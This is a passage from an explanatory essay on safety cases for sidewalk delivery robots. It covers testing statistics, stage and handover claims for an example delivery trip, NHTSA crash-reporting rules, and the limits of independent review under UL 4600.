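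New software can weaken older evidence. Suppose 2,000 robots each drive 10 miles a day and the company changes their software every 30 days. Each version covers 600,000 miles. Even with no injuries, the company could not rule out a rate of five injuries per million miles from those miles alone. Miles from earlier versions still provide some evidence if the change was small, but the company has to explain why the change could not affect the hazard in question.

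Near misses accumulate faster than injuries. After 100 near misses, a company can estimate their rate to within about 20%. But near misses predict injuries only if the two rates rise and fall together. A new brake, for example, might turn many near misses into comfortable stops without helping the robot detect a child it would otherwise overlook.

### A short safety case for the example trip

The top claim could read: *robots of this model, with this software, carry meals from building A to the fifth floor of building B in the stated weather and hours, at a level of risk that the city and both building owners have accepted.* Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers often decide which risks are acceptable on behalf of the people who bear them. Naming the city and the owners only partly fixes this, because passers-by still have no direct say.

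The case then needs a claim for each stage.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in building A | The robot cannot move while its lid is open | Test of the interlock; staff training records |
| Path | It stops for people in front of and behind it, including small children | Wet and dry braking tests; supervised runs; contact log |
| Road crossing | It enters only when the signal and the traffic both allow it, and has room to leave | Tests at night; trials with approaching vehicles; site survey |
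| Lift | It stays still among passengers and gives up the lift in an emergency | Joint test with the lift company, including a fire alarm during a ride |
| Fifth-floor corridor | People can get past while it waits | Measured widths; inspection with the tenant |

These claims could all be true while the trip as a whole is unsafe, so the case also needs claims for the handovers.

| Handover | Claim | Evidence |
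|---|---|---|
| Building A to path | The robot can stop for someone hidden by the door | Runs with a dummy emerging at walking pace |
| Path to crossing | It waits clear of the kerb ramp | Site inspection; check of the map and actual stopping positions |
| Street to building B | It loads the right map and can brake with wet wheels | At least 300 supervised entries in varied weather |
| Lobby to lift | Robot and lift agree on who is using the lift, even if the network fails | Tests that cut the connection at every step |
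| Lift to corridor | It confirms the floor before leaving | Runs with deliberately wrong floor data |
| Software to remote operator | Only one of them controls the robot at a time | Drills; command logs |

The figure of 300 entries comes from the same rule. If there were no failures, the true failure rate would be below about 1% at 95% confidence. That limit is adequate if a failure means the robot waits outside the door, but not if it means the robot hits someone.

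The safety case is weakest for the road crossing after dark, where a failure could kill someone and nobody can do enough direct testing. Suppose the operator wants to show that a robot enters against the signal, without noticing a vehicle, less than once in a million crossings. The operator would need three million crossings without such an error. A service that makes 100 deliveries a day crosses the road 200 times a day, counting return trips, so this would take 41 years.

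The operator can instead test the two layers of protection, signal reading and vehicle detection, separately. About 30,000 correct signal readings would support an error rate below one in 10,000. About 3,000 successful detections of approaching vehicles would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the layers fail independently, both fail together less than once in 10 million crossings, or once in 137 years on this route. If darkness causes both to fail at once, the same test results are consistent with a joint failure as often as once in 10,000 crossings, or every 50 days.

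The argument therefore depends mostly on independence, which neither set of tests measures. In Tallinn, the robot misread the signal and also failed to avoid the bus. The operator could add a radio message from the traffic signal, which glare cannot affect, or use radar to detect vehicles. If it does neither, it should stop using the crossing after dark. The untested fire alarm in the lift is also a serious gap, but the owner and operator could largely close it in an afternoon.

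### Who has to report an accident

Keeping a safety case up to date requires accident reports. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires them from robotaxi companies and other named makers and operators of automated vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an air bag deploys or a vehicle needs a tow. Many crashes that damage only property go into a report the following month. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

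Two of the order's rules would be useful for delivery robots. A company must report an alleged crash without waiting to verify the facts or accept the injured person's account. The order also covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, even if a person took control at the last moment.

The duty applies only to companies that NHTSA has named. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts 106 of them. The list that accompanied the 2025 order includes Avride, which also develops self-driving cars, but not Serve, Starship or Coco. The order defines a motor vehicle as one built primarily for public roads, so a robot built for pavements probably falls outside it. In that case, the operator's reporting duties depend mainly on state law, the city's permit and contracts with landowners.

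Simply extending the robotaxi rules to pavements would still miss some of the harm that delivery robots cause.

| Event | Would the robotaxi rules require a report? |
|---|---|
| A robot knocks over a pedestrian, as in Tempe | Yes, within five days |
| A robot breaks a bus shelter, as in Chicago | Yes, the following month if nobody is hurt |
| A bus hits a robot and an injured passenger goes to hospital | Yes, within five days |
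| A bus brakes hard, misses the robot, and passengers fall | No, because there is no impact |
| A robot blocks a kerb ramp, as in Pittsburgh | No |

NHTSA also does not collect data on total mileage or near misses. It argues that reporting them would add to companies' work, and that the order exists to find defects early, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable for a regulator that can open an investigation and demand more data. A city deciding whether to renew a permit usually lacks that power, so it should require companies to report the number of trips and crossings along with accidents.

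Even a legal duty to report crashes does not guarantee complete records. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised NHTSA for missing a chance to address underreporting. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news coverage and complaints for unreported crashes. It rejected a requirement for independent verification because that would delay the reports. A city could take a quick report first and check it afterwards.

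### When a safety case is only paperwork

Critics object that a company writes its safety case to persuade others, and so collects evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed it was safe, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case largely as a paperwork exercise. A fleet operator that has made millions of deliveries could easily make the same assumption.

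Independent review is the usual answer, but its value depends on who the reviewer is. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as a self-audit. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the assessor may be an employee of the company, although Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, encourages companies to use an outside body. Companies also receive no special certificate for conforming and need not announce that they conform. A city or building owner should therefore choose the assessor, or at least approve the choice, and read the findings. The assessor also needs access to failed tests and the right to request new tests, since a company can otherwise present only the tests that went well.

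The other reply is to make the case easy to disprove. Each claim can have a measurement and a limit, which UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator. If the claim is that robots never wait on kerb ramps, one verified photograph of a robot waiting on a ramp disproves it. Moving one point on the map is then not enough, and the operator has to find out why the robot waited there and check every other ramp on its routes.

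This works only if exceeding the limits has consequences. Before the service starts, the operator and the city can agree which findings will stop it. For example, if a robot entered a crossing on red, the fleet would stop using every crossing where the same fault could occur until someone had tested the remedy there. Without such an agreement, the operator has to decide whether to suspend its own service when it has the most to lose by stopping.
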